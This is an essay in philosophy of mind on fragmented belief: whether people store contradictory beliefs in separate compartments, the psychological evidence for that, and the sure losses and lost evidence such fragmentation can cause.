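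Murre calculates that the 1975 effect had a standardised difference of at least 2.7, and researchers normally call 0.8 large. Across many experiments with other changes of place, the typical figure is about 0.25. With a difference of 0.25, a person tested where they learned the words would outscore a person tested elsewhere about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if place made no difference. Sixteen divers are too few to detect an effect that small reliably, so Murre's result casts doubt on the size of the original effect but not on whether context-dependent memory exists.

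The difference between 57 and 50 is much smaller than sealed fragments would produce, since people tested in the wrong place still recall most of what they would have recalled in the right one. The words on a list also don't contradict anything, so even a large effect would show only that surroundings help recall.

Hupbach and colleagues (2008) studied what happens when people reopen an old memory. They had people memorise twenty everyday objects, and later a second list. Before the second list, the experimenters reminded one group of the first session in the room where it had taken place. The other group learned the second list in a different room, with a different experimenter and no reminder. When the reminded group later tried to recall the first list, they included many objects from the second, but they did not include objects from the first list when recalling the second. The other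 group mixed up the lists less often, and equally in both directions.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum take this as evidence that the reminder reopened the fragment for the first list, so the new objects were stored there. It is among their better evidence for Locality, because one uniformly updated store should mix the lists in both directions. But a single store that also records the circumstances of learning could produce the same asymmetry. The reminded group learned the second list while thinking about the first session, so the second list's objects would be linked to both sessions and the first list's objects only to the first.

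### Beliefs about oneself

Bendaña and Mandelbaum's prediction about the most stubborn beliefs rests on studies of effort. Gerard and Mathewson (1966) found that people who received stronger electric shocks during an initiation liked the group they had joined more. The proposed explanation is that people reason unconsciously that only an idiot would go through this for a group they didn't like, that they are not idiots, and that they must therefore like the group. The effect disappears in people with low self-esteem, who may not accept the second premise.

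Since the effect occurs with all kinds of decisions, Bendaña and Mandelbaum infer that the belief "I am not an idiot" is in almost every fragment. The studies suggest that people protect their good opinion of themselves more strongly than they protect arithmetic, which counts against Conservatism. But the studies do not show that people store many copies of that opinion, because one copy that a person can reach from anywhere would explain the results equally well. The Web treats every belief as a single copy of this kind.

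### Believing two theories at once

In *Dead and Alive*, Wood, Douglas and Sutton (2012) reported what looked like direct evidence of contradictory beliefs. The more strongly people believed that Princess Diana had faked her own death, the more strongly they believed that someone had murdered her. The researchers found the same relation between believing that Osama bin Laden was still alive and believing that he was already dead when American forces raided his compound.

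Ratings of two rival theories can be positively correlated even if nobody believes both. Suppose that 100 people rate two theories about a death, that it was murder and that it was faked, on a scale from 1 to 7 where anything above 4 is agreement. Sixty accept the official story and rate both theories 1. Twenty rate murder 5 and faking 3, and another twenty rate murder 3 and faking 5. Each of these forty doubters agrees with one theory and disagrees with the other. Yet the correlation over all 100 people is about 0.69, because the sixty who accept the official story rate both theories lower than the doubters do.

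Van Prooijen and colleagues (2023) made this objection in *Just Dead, Not Alive* and tested it with new and larger samples. They found that the positive correlations came largely from people who disbelieved both theories, and they saw little sign that believers in one theory tended to believe its rival. The conspiracy findings therefore no longer give much support to the idea that people store contradictions.

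Allen, Fischer and Engelhardt (2026), in *Direct or Indirect Realism?*, avoided this problem by counting the individuals who agreed with both sides. They studied what people think happens when they see something. One theory is that a person looking at an orange just sees the orange, and the other is that they see a mental image of it. Two samples, of 500 and 319 adults, rated statements of each theory on a 7-point scale and then judged animations. In one animation, an arrow travelled from an apple to an eye, and a screen showing the apple appeared inside the head.

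Between 13 and 26 per cent agreed with the statements of both theories, depending on the sample and the method of classification. Including people who agreed with the statements of only the first theory but accepted the animation of the second raised the range to 21–31 per cent. Most of those who agreed with both said, when asked, that the two theories were incompatible.

The researchers checked in several ways whether these were beliefs or answers people made up on the spot. When 59 people in a third study and 40 from the second repeated the survey after about a month, their two sets of ratings correlated at between 0.60 and 0.75. In the third study, as predicted, people who leaned towards mental images were less confident that they could rule out being a brain in a vat with artificial experiences. Contrary to another prediction, people's theory of vision made no difference to whether they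 said that someone hallucinating a tiger "sees" it.

Agreement bias, the habit of agreeing with whatever a survey says, is harder to exclude. The researchers reversed the order of the answers for half the participants and found no difference. That would detect people who always choose the top option, but not people who look for "agree" wherever it is on the list. Such habits can also last for months, so the repeat survey does not rule them out. In the second sample, 23 per cent scored above the midpoint on both theories, and 22 per cent scored at or below it on both. One would expect a similar balance if some people rate most statements high and others rate most of them low. People saw the conflict, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but they made that judgement only after giving their ratings.

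The answers also did not divide neatly into two theories. About 75 per cent of people either accepted all the statements of direct seeing or rejected them all, but only 59 per cent were as consistent about mental images. Allen and colleagues conclude that people have many small sets of beliefs about vision rather than two comprehensive ones. It is equally possible that many people have no settled theory of vision.

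Allen and colleagues also review research on people who learned a scientific theory after holding a naive one. When scientifically educated adults judge statements under time pressure, they are slower and less accurate on scientific truths that conflict with the naive theory. Patients with Alzheimer's disease answer more like young children, which suggests that the naive theory had remained in memory. Harris and Gimenez (2005) found that people give a supernatural account of death in a religious setting and a biological account in a secular one.

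This is good evidence that learning a new theory does not erase the old one. But the delays suggest that the naive theory is active while people use the scientific one, and that they have to suppress it. If the two theories were in fragments that guided behaviour one at a time, the naive theory would not slow people down.

### Separate stores or one store with cues

Bendaña and Mandelbaum acknowledge in a footnote that someone might have two databases and be able to use only one at a time, or one database and be able to reach only half of it. They see no important difference between these possibilities and write that they have "absolutely no idea" how to find out which is true. So by their own account, the experiments support a claim about access to beliefs. Norby's argument from memory cues starts from a similar observation.

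This difference affects whether errors stay contained. If a contradiction persists because nothing has reminded the person of the other belief, any reminder might let an error spread, whereas reminders should do much less if the stores are truly separate. Most of the evidence does not require separate stores. The results on renewal, word lists, repeated guesses and corrected news stories all fit a single store in which the situation makes some things easier to recall than others, and some of them involve no contradiction.

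The evidence for separate stores comes mainly from experiments on knowledge partitioning, each of which provides only part of it. The bushfire experts contradicted themselves about a subject they understood, but without control groups, the study could not show that their knowledge of one kind of fire had no influence on their predictions about the other. The people who learned the curve did show this separation, but they had little reason to think that the labels were irrelevant. A decisive experiment would teach people a single rule in two settings, have them state that the setting makes no difference, and then test whether they still answer in one setting as if they had never been in the other.

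## Whether fragments are real or merely redescribe behaviour

The experiments mostly support a claim about which beliefs people can use in which situations. Norby argues that calling those groups of beliefs "fragments" adds nothing to that claim. His example is Magellan, whose beliefs about two streets conflict as Lewis's did. Norby agrees that such people exist and that they are a problem for the ordinary view that people act as if their beliefs were true, but he denies that fragments explain such cases.

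### Norby's argument

Norby first looks for a psychological structure that a fragment could be. Memory does have divisions, and knowledge of animals, for instance, seems to depend on a different system from knowledge of tools. But whether someone recalls a belief also depends on cues, and a cue can bring back one memory while leaving others in the same system dormant. You might not be able to name Oregon's capital until someone gives you the letters "Sal". Norby imagines a woman who believes that octopuses have eight legs, that they are not arachnids, and that every creature with eight legs is an arachnid. A picture of an octopus reminds her of her beliefs about octopuses but not of the rule about legs, so she doesn't notice the conflict. All three beliefs could be in one memory system, in which case the boundary between fragments would have to fall within that system.

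A defender can answer that a fragment is a theorist's tool and need not match any part of memory. The tool must then be justified by its ability to predict behaviour. The obvious law is that if you believe p, you will act as if p is true whenever the fragment containing p is active. But Norby finds no account of what makes a fragment active, except that its beliefs are guiding what the person does. On that definition, the law becomes the tautology that when you are disposed to act as if p is true, you are disposed to act as if p is true.

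Knowledge can be active in the psychologists' sense without affecting what a person does, so the law would be false on that reading. One could instead list the conditions in which people use a belief, such as a recent reminder. Norby thinks we could then predict behaviour from the list alone and drop the fragments.

That leaves the weaker law that if you believe p, you will act as if p is true in some circumstances. But people also do this with things they don't believe. Suppose someone tells you, "The man with the gold tooth stole my hat." You know the tooth isn't gold, but you let it pass and go on talking as if it were. Stalnaker calls this acceptance, which doesn't require belief. The weaker law fits acceptance as well as it fits belief, so it doesn't capture what is distinctive about belief.

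### How fine the rows should be

Elga and Rayo compare access tables to ordinary decision theory, which assigns people credences without any claim about how brains store them, so the tables don't need a counterpart in psychology. Two aliens with completely different brains could have the same information available in the same choice condition. A row of a table can therefore cut across memory systems, and the octopus case is no objection to it.

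Their answer to the charge of triviality is that a table's rows should divide situations finely enough to account for as many of the person's rational dispositions as possible, but coarsely enough to describe those dispositions reasonably systematically. A table that meets both requirements is not trivial. The general law is empty until someone fills in the conditions, but so is the statement that people act on their beliefs until someone specifies the beliefs. A specific claim, such as "On the train, Lewis uses a map on which the tracks run north–south", could easily be false.

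Norby would reply that the condition "on the train", rather than the fragment, explains the behaviour. But separate conditions for each belief leave open whether the beliefs change together, whereas a row implies that they do. If Lewis points along the tracks for north, his train row implies that he will also expect Nassau Street to run north–south and look for the sunset out of a side window. Magellan's case supports fragments only if his answers change together in this way.

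Elga and Rayo can also deal with the gold tooth, because they deny that having information in one row is enough for belief. You wouldn't mention a gold tooth if the police asked you to describe the man, so you lack most of the dispositions that go with believing in it. But this makes the difference one of degree, and Magellan's beliefs also guide only part of what he does.

The difference is clearer when money is at stake. If someone interrupts the conversation and offers you £10 to say correctly whether the tooth is gold, you will say that it isn't. If someone makes Lewis the same offer about the tracks while he is on the train, he will say that they run north–south. So the information that the tooth is gold shouldn't be in any of your rows. Your knowledge that it isn't gold and your wish to keep talking explain what you say in the conversation.

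The phrase "reasonably systematic" is the weak point, because Elga and Rayo don't say how many rows are too many, and the table may need a great many. Ron, who plays chess well but gives bad advice, needs different rows for different kinds of behaviour in the same room. Egan worries that a theorist could fit a table to anything, and thinks there should be some pattern of behaviour that would make it wrong to credit a person with beliefs and desires.

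### Fragments as parts of memory

Bendaña and Mandelbaum avoid this problem by making fragments real structures in memory. Sara Aronowitz, in a 2023 review of the collection edited by Borgoni and colleagues, points out that on this view the number of fragments a person has is a fact about her, so a theorist can't multiply them at will. The view also allows a new fragment to form without any conflict. Someone who sees a chart of pastries in a Portuguese class might store it apart from what else she knows about pastries, even if nothing in it contradicts the rest. If fragments are only patterns in behaviour, she has no separate fragment until some of her behaviour is at odds with the rest.

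The reply settles what a fragment is, but not how to count fragments. A psychologist still has to infer their number from people's behaviour, and can infer too many.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum therefore propose rules, which they call speculative, for how fragments work. A new environment opens a new fragment, with the person's concept of the place as its heading. Something the person sees or hears starts a search through the headings, not the contents. If no heading matches, the search turns to another noticeable feature of the situation, then to a recently used fragment, and finally to the largest one. If two fragments with conflicting contents become active together, they merge, and the weaker belief is deleted or set aside.

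These rules define activation by the search that leads to a fragment, so the law about active fragments is no longer true by definition. Suppose you have visited a café called Bar Bert, and a friend later tells you more about it in another café, Cafe Cat. The new facts go into the Cafe Cat fragment. The rules surprisingly predict that when someone mentions Bar Bert, you will open the Bar Bert fragment, even if you learned more about the place at Cafe Cat. An experimenter could teach people facts about a café, some while they are inside it and some elsewhere, and test which they recall faster on hearing its name.

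The octopus case is harder for them than for Elga and Rayo. They can say that the woman learned about octopuses at an aquarium and about arachnids at school. But if she learned everything in one lesson, then on their view revision should have started, whereas on Norby's account the conflict could last until a cue brought the beliefs together. The difference would be clearest with a plain contradiction, because these fragments need not contain everything that follows from their contents.

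Bendaña and Mandelbaum favour a theory, based on experiments by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, that people automatically believe every statement they take in and reject it only afterwards, with effort. On this theory, you did briefly believe that the tooth was gold. If you were too distracted to reject that belief, you should later act as if the tooth were gold, even outside the conversation. Bendaña and Mandelbaum admit that the theory is controversial, and if it is wrong, they need another way to separate acceptance from belief.

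Schwitzgebel rejects this approach. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), he argues that theories which identify beliefs with stored representations claim too much about how the mind is built and treat "a cartoon sketch of the mind" as real. But Bendaña argues in *Fragmentation and Some Applications* (2024) that even a minimal version of fragmentation weakens the simple theory that beliefs are just dispositions. In 2021, however, he and Mandelbaum had written that they had not established their view and suspected the truth lay between separate fragments and a single web.

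### The best interpretation

Egan describes another way to limit the number of fragments, which he finds in Elga and Rayo and in work by Williams. A theorist should credit people with whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of them overall, given their evidence and everything they do. Extra fragments count against an interpretation unless they explain enough to justify them. Elga and Rayo leave open whether one such table is the person's real state or just the most useful model.

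This handles the gold tooth well. You have seen that the tooth isn't gold, so crediting you with a belief that it is would imply that you ignored your evidence, while crediting you with ordinary politeness raises no such problem. Magellan's directions make more sense if we credit him with two maps than with one impossible map. We probably don't need fragments to explain the woman who is wrong about octopuses. If she would see the problem as soon as someone asked whether an octopus is an arachnid, it is simpler to say that she has never put the three beliefs together.

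But interpreters can disagree about how much weight to give simplicity, and two of them could attribute different numbers of fragments to Magellan without either making a mistake. They need an independent way to tell when an extra fragment explains something.

### Fragments and mental files

Mental files raise a similar problem. A mental file is a body of information that someone keeps about one thing under one way of thinking of it. Aronowitz's example is a person who has heard of Havel the politician and Havel the playwright but doesn't realise that they are the same man. This person might believe that the politician is tall and the playwright is short. Given the mistake, these beliefs are consistent, and the person can use both in the same conversation. Lewis's two fragments, however, contained different accounts of what he knew was one street, so two files on Nassau Street would not explain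 his contradiction.

Murez argues in *Belief Fragments and Mental Files* (2021) that files and fragments do different jobs and that a good model of belief includes both. He also thinks that each threatens to be either "explanatorily lightweight or empirically refuted". Norby's argument illustrates this dilemma for fragments. If a fragment is whatever beliefs happen to be guiding someone, it explains nothing. If it is a sealed compartment of memory, then cues that retrieve a single belief from the compartment count against it.

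Someone can take a position between these two by claiming that a person's answers fall into a few stable, consistent sets and leaving the mechanism to psychologists. This claim could turn out to be false, so it isn't empty, and evidence about memory systems doesn't refute it.

### Predicting the other half

We can test whether fragments are real by fitting a table with few rows to half of a person's choices and using it to predict the other half. If they are real, the table should predict better than both a unified model and a table with a separate row for every situation.

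Suppose Nora is asked forty times whether the train tracks run roughly north–south or east–west, and she answers each time. Twenty of these occasions are on Nassau Street and twenty on the train, and the weather, the hour and the person asking also vary. She gets the same reward for a correct answer each time, so a change in what she wants can't explain a change in her answer. She says "north–south" nine times in ten on the train and "east–west" nine times in ten on the street. The exceptions are random slips.

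We fit three models to ten occasions on the street and ten on the train. The unified model must give the same answer everywhere. The two-row table gives one answer for the street and one for the train. The twenty-row table records what Nora said on each occasion, and for a new occasion it copies her answer from the most similar old one in the same place.

For comparison, suppose Guy has no idea which way the tracks run and tosses a coin each time. The table shows how many answers out of twenty each model gets right. Nora's fitted answers contain exactly one slip in each place, and the other figures are averages.

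| Model | Nora, fitted half | Nora, other half | Guy, fitted half | Guy, other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified, one answer | 10 | 10 | 11.8 | 10 |
| Two rows | 18 | 18 | 12.5 | 10 |
| One row per occasion | 20 | 16.4 | 20 | 10 |

The table with twenty rows fits both people perfectly, which is the problem that worried Egan, because such a table can fit even a coin's tosses. It does worse on the new half of Nora's answers because it has copied her slips along with her habits. A copied answer matches a new one if both are typical or both are slips, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of the time, or for 16.4 answers out of twenty on average. Statisticians call this overfitting, which means treating accidents in the data as part of the pattern. The two rows leave out the slips and get 90 per cent.

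In Guy's case, extra rows improve the fit but never the predictions. A working answer to how fine the rows should be is therefore to add a row only if it improves predictions about choices that weren't used to select it.

A unified model might explain some cases, because a question can itself give someone information, as the suggestion "Gretl" may have done for Lucille. Aronowitz objects that access tables treat gaining information this way as a mere change in frame of mind. But Nora hears the same words in both places, so the question can't explain why her answers differ.

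Nora's results would still not satisfy Norby, because two habits of speech would produce them as easily as two maps. In a stronger test, we would fit the rows only to what she says about the tracks, then ask which way the street runs, where the sun will set and which way she would walk to go north. If each answer independently had an even chance of following either map, all three would agree with her answer about the tracks only one time in eight. If they nearly always agree, a list of separate habits would not explain it. An experimenter could run the same test on an AI model, with far more questions.

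### The version that survives

Norby's argument defeats the view that any set of beliefs a person uses in some situations but not others is a fragment, but not the view that some people have a few consistent pictures of a subject, each of which settles many questions at once. This second view must predict that a person's answers to new questions change together when the setting changes, and mostly stay the same when something irrelevant changes. It must also limit how easily cues can bring up single beliefs. If one reminder can bring a single belief from the street map into Lewis's thinking on the train without the rest, he has scattered memories rather than two maps.

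Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, suggests another way the view could fail. She thinks a defender might answer Norby by using memory research to predict when each fragment is active, but she denies that people use only one fragment at a time. A smoker who has failed to quit several times may expect to fail again, because of the record, and also expect to succeed, because of the new resolution, and may draw on both beliefs in deciding whether to give away the cigarettes. The example is not decisive, because an ordinary credence between 0 and 1 could also produce a mixture of hope and precaution. But if people regularly gave confident answers that needed premises from two conflicting rows, no table of consistent rows would predict them.

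The surviving view covers fewer cases than its defenders usually claim. It leaves out Jack and Lucille, whose lapses each concern a single fact, so no group of beliefs changes together. The bushfire experts are better candidates, because the label on a fire changed their predictions in a regular way. Lewis may be another, but we don't know whether his related beliefs, such as where the sun would set, also changed when he was on the train.

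## What damage inconsistent fragments still do

Suppose that Lewis and the bushfire experts each really did have two pictures of one subject, both internally consistent but contradicting each other. The contradiction could do logical damage if it led them to believe everything, and practical damage if it led them to act badly or let others exploit them. It could also do evidential damage if they never used the evidence in one fragment to correct a mistake in another.

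Separation contains the logical damage, because no fragment holds both halves of the contradiction. Lewis still has ordinary false beliefs and whatever he infers from them within a fragment. But this benefit is smaller than it sounds, because people who discover a contradiction in their beliefs don't infer everything from it. Explosion is a problem more for theories of belief than for believers, so the case for containment has to rest on the other two kinds of damage.

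### Egan's case for quarantine

Egan argues that people with unreliable ways of forming beliefs can be better off fragmented. If they can't stop unreliable beliefs from forming, they can at least quarantine them, which limits what they infer from those beliefs and how much of their behaviour the beliefs guide.

The argument assumes that some beliefs form automatically. Perception is the obvious case, and *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* reads Egan's 2008 paper as specifically about perceptual beliefs. Mandelbaum (2014) goes further and argues that we generally believe what people tell us, even when we know it is false. *Imagination and delusion* cites an experiment in which people formed beliefs that matched the feedback on their performance, even though Wegner had told them that he had fixed it in advance. Egan needs only the weaker claim that people sometimes can't help believing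 something they have good reason to doubt.

Suppose Ruth immediately believes whatever her neighbour Colin tells her. He says the bridge will be closed on Friday, but the council's notices say it will be open. When Colin and the council disagree, the council is right nine times in ten. Ten of Ruth's decisions depend on whether the bridge will be open. She makes one while talking to Colin and the other nine later at home.

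| What Ruth does with Colin's statement | Expected wrong decisions out of ten |
|---|---|
| Lets it replace her old belief everywhere | 10 × 0.9 = 9 |
| Quarantines it, so that it guides only the decision she makes while talking to him | 0.9 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.8 |
| Never believes it | 10 × 0.1 = 1 |

Quarantining the error is much better than letting it spread, but worse than not believing Colin at all. Egan's argument therefore applies only to people who can't give a source the weight it deserves.

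Inference strengthens the case. Egan also notes in his 2021 paper that people who give up a discredited belief often keep the conclusions they drew from it. Suppose Ruth has drawn twelve conclusions from her belief that the bridge is closed. If she overlooks a quarter of them when she learns that Colin was wrong, she is left with three unsupported beliefs. If quarantine had limited her to two conclusions, the same rate would leave her with an average of half an unsupported belief.

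But quarantine stops true beliefs from spreading just as well as false ones. If Colin worked for the council and were right nine times in ten when he contradicted the notices, letting his statement spread would lead to one wrong decision on average, while quarantining it would lead to 0.1 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.2. Separation helps only if the beliefs Ruth keeps apart are less reliable than the ones she uses in their place, and she needs some way to tell which beliefs are less reliable.

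### A sure loss between two fragments

Differences between fragments can also cost a person money. Dana's credence that there will be a rail strike is 0.7 at her office, where fragment A guides her, and 0.4 at home, where fragment B guides her.

Someone at the office offers Dana a ticket that pays £1 if there is a strike. The price is 70p, which she thinks is fair, and she buys it. At home, the same person offers to buy the ticket back for 40p, which now seems fair to her, and she sells. She no longer has the ticket, so she has lost 30p whether or not there is a strike. The exploiter could make each offer look attractive, not just fair, by charging 69p and paying 41p. Dana would then expect to gain a penny on each trade, but would lose 28p overall.

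The fragmented choice rule uses only the active fragment, so both attractive trades are rational under it. Thinking would not protect Dana as it protected Watson from Moriarty's bet, because each of her two credences in a strike is coherent and logic cannot show which is wrong.

The exploiter needs to know Dana's two credences and which situation brings out each one, but not whether there will be a strike. He must also be able to trade with her in both situations before the ticket pays out, and she must not connect the two trades.

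The loss grows with the stake, the gap between the credences and the number of crossings, meaning changes from one fragment to the other:

loss = stake × gap × crossings.

With a £100 ticket and a gap of 0.3, each crossing costs Dana £30. To profit from every crossing, the exploiter has her sell two tickets at home, the one she holds and one she owes him. When she returns to the office, she buys two, one to settle the debt and one to keep. Three crossings would cost her £90 by the time she sells the last ticket.

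### What the sure loss proves

Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the standard argument is that people whose credences break the laws of probability will find a set of bets acceptable even though it guarantees a loss, so their credences ought to obey those laws. Many philosophers have found this unconvincing. Christensen (1996) reports their objection that no clever bookmaker both knows our credences and can force us to bet.

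Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, replies that the bets only illustrate an existing flaw, which is giving the same thing two different values at the same time. He calls this "divided-mind inconsistency". The bookmaker exploits it by selling the person something at the higher value and buying it back at the lower one. Armendt does not think this flaw makes anyone crazy or blameworthy. It may be minor, and other considerations may outweigh it.

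Dana can also lose money without a bookmaker, even if nobody knows her credences or is trying to exploit her. Suppose she books a hotel room near the office whenever a strike seems likely enough, then cancels it at home because it seems a waste of money. Each cancellation costs her £10.

Armendt distinguishes having a divided mind from changing one's mind. People who change their minds normally have a reason, such as new evidence, but Dana learns nothing on the way home and will return to 0.7 in the morning. A defender could still say that she changes her mind between the office and home, but if she already has both dispositions, as Stalnaker thought people in her position could, then she is divided rather than fickle.

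We can hold Dana's two fragments to a standard that we don't apply to two people, because she pays for both trades. Two friends with credences of 0.7 and 0.4 could lose 30p between them in the same way, but each would bear only their own share of the result, and we wouldn't call either of them irrational. A couple who disagreed about the strike and shared a bank account would have a reason to talk before either of them bet.

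Groups with shared aims offer a better defence. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2009), in *A Dutch Book for Group Decision-Making?*, describe three rational players who seem open to a sure loss but are not. In one version, a separate toss of a fair coin decides whether each player's hat is red or blue, and the players share their winnings. The chance that the hats are not all the same colour is 3/4, so the group buys a £3 ticket that pays £4 if the colours differ. Each player then sees the other two hats, and the bookmaker offers the group a single £2 ticket that pays £4 if all three hats match.

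At least one player always sees two matching hats, and that player's credence that all three match is 1/2. If she buys the ticket on that basis, the group has spent £5 on two tickets that together pay exactly £4. But she should consider when her decision would matter. If all three hats match, the other players also see matching pairs, and if they would buy the ticket anyway, her purchase adds nothing. If the hats don't all match, she is the only one who sees a pair, and her purchase loses £2. So she should decline, even though her credence is 1/2. If she expects the others to decline too, the ticket is an even bet and she gives up nothing by refusing it. Bovens and Rabinowicz conclude that a degree of belief is not the same as a betting rate. They return to the story in *Bets on hats* (2011), where they stress that the players have different information and decide independently, much as fragments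 might.

Dana could protect herself in a similar way if she knew how she was divided. If she knew at the office that she would sell the ticket at home for 40p, she would see that buying it for 70p meant a loss. She could also make a rule never to pay more than 40p for such a ticket or sell one for less than 70p, so that nobody could profit from the gap. But if 0.7 is the right credence, the rule will make her turn down tickets at 50p that are worth 70p. To follow it, she also needs a belief about her division that is available in both fragments, and that belief already gives her a reason to find out which credence is wrong.

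Mahtani's *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* examines what it means to call such a loss "guaranteed". The idea is that if we hold people's credences fixed and vary the rest of the world, they lose in every case where they accept the bets. Even if we hold Dana's access table fixed, she loses only in cases where she crosses between fragments and meets the offers in the right places. Someone with a single incoherent credence function, by contrast, could lose on bets offered all at once.

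### Evidence that never comes together

Never crossing between fragments prevents losses like Dana's but makes evidential damage worse. Imani is an engineer who has to decide whether to close a bridge because a cable may be damaged. Her credence that it is damaged starts at 0.5, and she will close the bridge only if that credence rises above 0.9. She has two independent tests, each of which gives the right verdict 80 per cent of the time. She hears the sound of the cable on site and reads a sensor log in her office, and both indicate damage.

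Each test is four times as likely to indicate damage when the cable is damaged as when it is sound (0.8 against 0.2). One positive result raises the odds of damage from 1:1 to 4:1, a credence of 0.80. Two raise them to 16:1, a credence of about 0.94. Imani would close the bridge if she combined the results, but if she keeps them in separate fragments, her credence is 0.80 both on site and in the office, and the bridge stays open.

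Among 100 such bridges, half of them with damaged cables, both tests indicate damage on 32 of the damaged bridges and 2 of the sound ones. An engineer who combined the results would close those 34, but Imani would leave them all open, including the 32 damaged ones. More evidence of the same kind wouldn't help her if each result went into a new fragment, because her confidence that a bridge was damaged would never exceed 0.80. Combining three such results would raise it to 64/65, or about 0.98.

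She could lower her threshold and close a bridge if either test indicated damage. She would then close 48 of the 50 damaged bridges, but also 18 of the 50 sound ones. If she combined the results and closed a bridge only when both tests indicated damage, she would have 2 false alarms. Lowering the threshold reduces missed damage but adds false alarms, and it does not recover what she loses by keeping the evidence apart.

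Her two fragments don't contradict each other. Her credence in damage is the same in both, so no one could profit by exploiting a gap between them, and nothing in her behaviour would alert her to the problem. Evidential damage can therefore be greatest when there are the fewest signs of inconsistency.

### Errors with several copies

When a correction does arrive, it may reach only one fragment. Bendaña and Mandelbaum hold that people store copies of one belief in many fragments, and Egan thinks that new evidence often updates some fragments and not others. Suppose that five fragments contain the same error, that each correction reaches only the active fragment, and that each fragment is equally likely to be active. The expected number of corrections needed to remove every copy is

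5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ≈ 11.4.

In a single body of belief, one correction would be enough. When beliefs are fragmented, an error corrected in one fragment can remain in another, especially one the person rarely uses, and guide a decision years after she has sincerely admitted the mistake.

Copies of the same evidence are also misleading when fragments are combined. If Imani had heard about the damage from one colleague and stored the report in two fragments, each fragment might again have a credence of 0.80. Treating these as independent evidence would raise her credence to 0.94, even though she had only one report.

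In *Comments on Elga and Rayo*, Egan suggests judging logical conclusions by how widely they spread through a person's fragments. We could judge corrections the same way, but counting fragments would be a poor measure because some guide much more behaviour than others, as Egan points out about information in general. Ruth's quarantine of Colin's statement also shows that wide spread is good only for information that deserves to spread.

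### Plans that need two fragments

A person may take the steps of a single plan in different situations. Suppose Tom believes at work that a wedding is on Saturday, and at home that it is on Sunday. At work he books a train for Saturday morning, and at home he books a hotel for Sunday night. Each booking makes sense given the fragment that guided it, and either fragment alone would have given him a plan that worked if its date was right. Together, the bookings leave him with nowhere to sleep on Saturday night whichever day the wedding is, so he faces a sure loss even though he has made no bets.

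The risk increases with the number of steps. If each step is equally likely to fall under either fragment, a two-step plan has a 1 in 2 chance of following a single fragment throughout, and a five-step plan has a 1 in 16 chance.

This limits how far separation can stand in for global consistency. Logics that divide up inconsistent information can stop Tom from inferring that the wedding is on both days, but they don't stop him from acting on both dates. His bookings still conflict when he is on the platform on Saturday, even if he never brings the two beliefs together.

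### Using the wrong fragment

Containment also depends on which fragment guides each decision. Egan describes someone who knows the layouts of Baltimore and New Brunswick. If her processing power is limited, she does well when only her Baltimore beliefs guide her in Baltimore and only her New Brunswick beliefs guide her in New Brunswick. If each set guides her in the other city instead, she does very badly, although her beliefs are the same and may all be true. Egan is unsure whether to call this a failure of rationality, but it harms the person either way.

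The harm from selecting the wrong fragment depends on what that fragment contains. Suppose Ruth has a one-in-five chance of mistakenly relying on Colin's statement in each of her nine decisions at home. Each decision then has a 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26 chance of being wrong. Her expected total rises from 1.8 wrong decisions to about 3.2, which is still much better than 9. Quarantining an error can therefore help even when selection is fairly poor, if the error would otherwise spread everywhere. The driver's two maps don't conflict, and keeping both available would take only some extra processing, so every mistake she makes in selecting between them is a loss caused by the separation.

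People are also likely to select the wrong fragment in unusual situations, because they learn which one to use from ordinary situations. Cherniak's Smith made this mistake when he held a match near a petrol tank.

### When containment works

Containment works best when few decisions cross the boundary between fragments, little is at stake in those that do, and the situation reliably brings out the right fragment. Fewer crossings mean fewer trades that someone can exploit and fewer plans that mix beliefs from two fragments. Lower stakes reduce the harm from each crossing. Reliable selection keeps an error within the part of life to which the person has confined it.

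Rare crossings between fragments are safe only if the fragments also contain little information that could correct each other. If Dana never went home, her losses would stop, but she would also lose any chance of learning that 0.7 was wrong. The driver meets this condition, since nothing she learns in Baltimore will correct her map of New Brunswick. Imani doesn't, because both of her fragments concern the same cable.

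For most of their working lives, the bushfire experts meet the conditions, because the label on a fire usually brings out the habit that suits the wind. But if one of them had to judge a back-burn in a strong downhill wind, the label would bring out the wrong habit, and a mistake about the fire's direction could kill people.

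## When it is rational to stay fragmented and when to merge

The bushfire experts would be safer in a strong downhill wind if they merged their two habits of prediction. But merging takes time and attention, and nobody can do it for everything they believe. Philosophers disagree about whether staying fragmented is a fault that only lack of time can excuse, or is often not a fault at all.

Egan divides the subject into four questions, which all arise for the driver who knows Baltimore and New Brunswick. Is it rational for her to keep the two layouts in separate fragments? Is keeping them separate better than mixing them up, or than having both available everywhere? When she hears that a road has closed, which fragments should she update? If only one fragment is guiding her, does it justify the turns she makes?

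Egan offers few answers beyond preferring that each layout guide her in its own city. More generally, if the evidence supports a claim, it seems better to have it in some fragment than in none, and better still to have it available for more purposes. But wrongly ignoring a predator is far worse than wrongly fleeing, so it can be best to act as if a predator is nearby even when the evidence suggests otherwise.

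### Whether unity is always better

The natural view is that people should unify their beliefs whenever doing so doesn't take too much effort. Someone who can access all her beliefs and weigh them correctly and effortlessly can ignore whatever doesn't matter to a decision, so it is hard to see what she would gain by losing access to some of them.

Egan thinks that unity does not always make a person more rational, though the opposite view is tempting to Egan. Suppose the evidence strongly suggests that a certain mushroom is poisonous. One forager consistently believes that it is safe. Another believes that it is poisonous when she is cooking, but has no opinion when she is out walking. The divided forager is more rational, since part of her responds to the evidence. But the example compares her only with someone who is unified and wrong, so it leaves open whether being unified and right would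 be better than either. Egan's argument for quarantining unreliable beliefs has the same limit.

A harder case is a belief that someone finds well supported but can't live by. A student leaves a philosophy seminar convinced that there is no causation, then goes to play billiards. Egan suggests that it may be rational for the sceptical belief to guide what she says in the seminar and for her ordinary beliefs to guide her shots. This student could avoid the split by expecting the balls to move as they always have, without believing that one makes another move. A better example is a student convinced that past experience is no guide to the future, because she couldn't do that.

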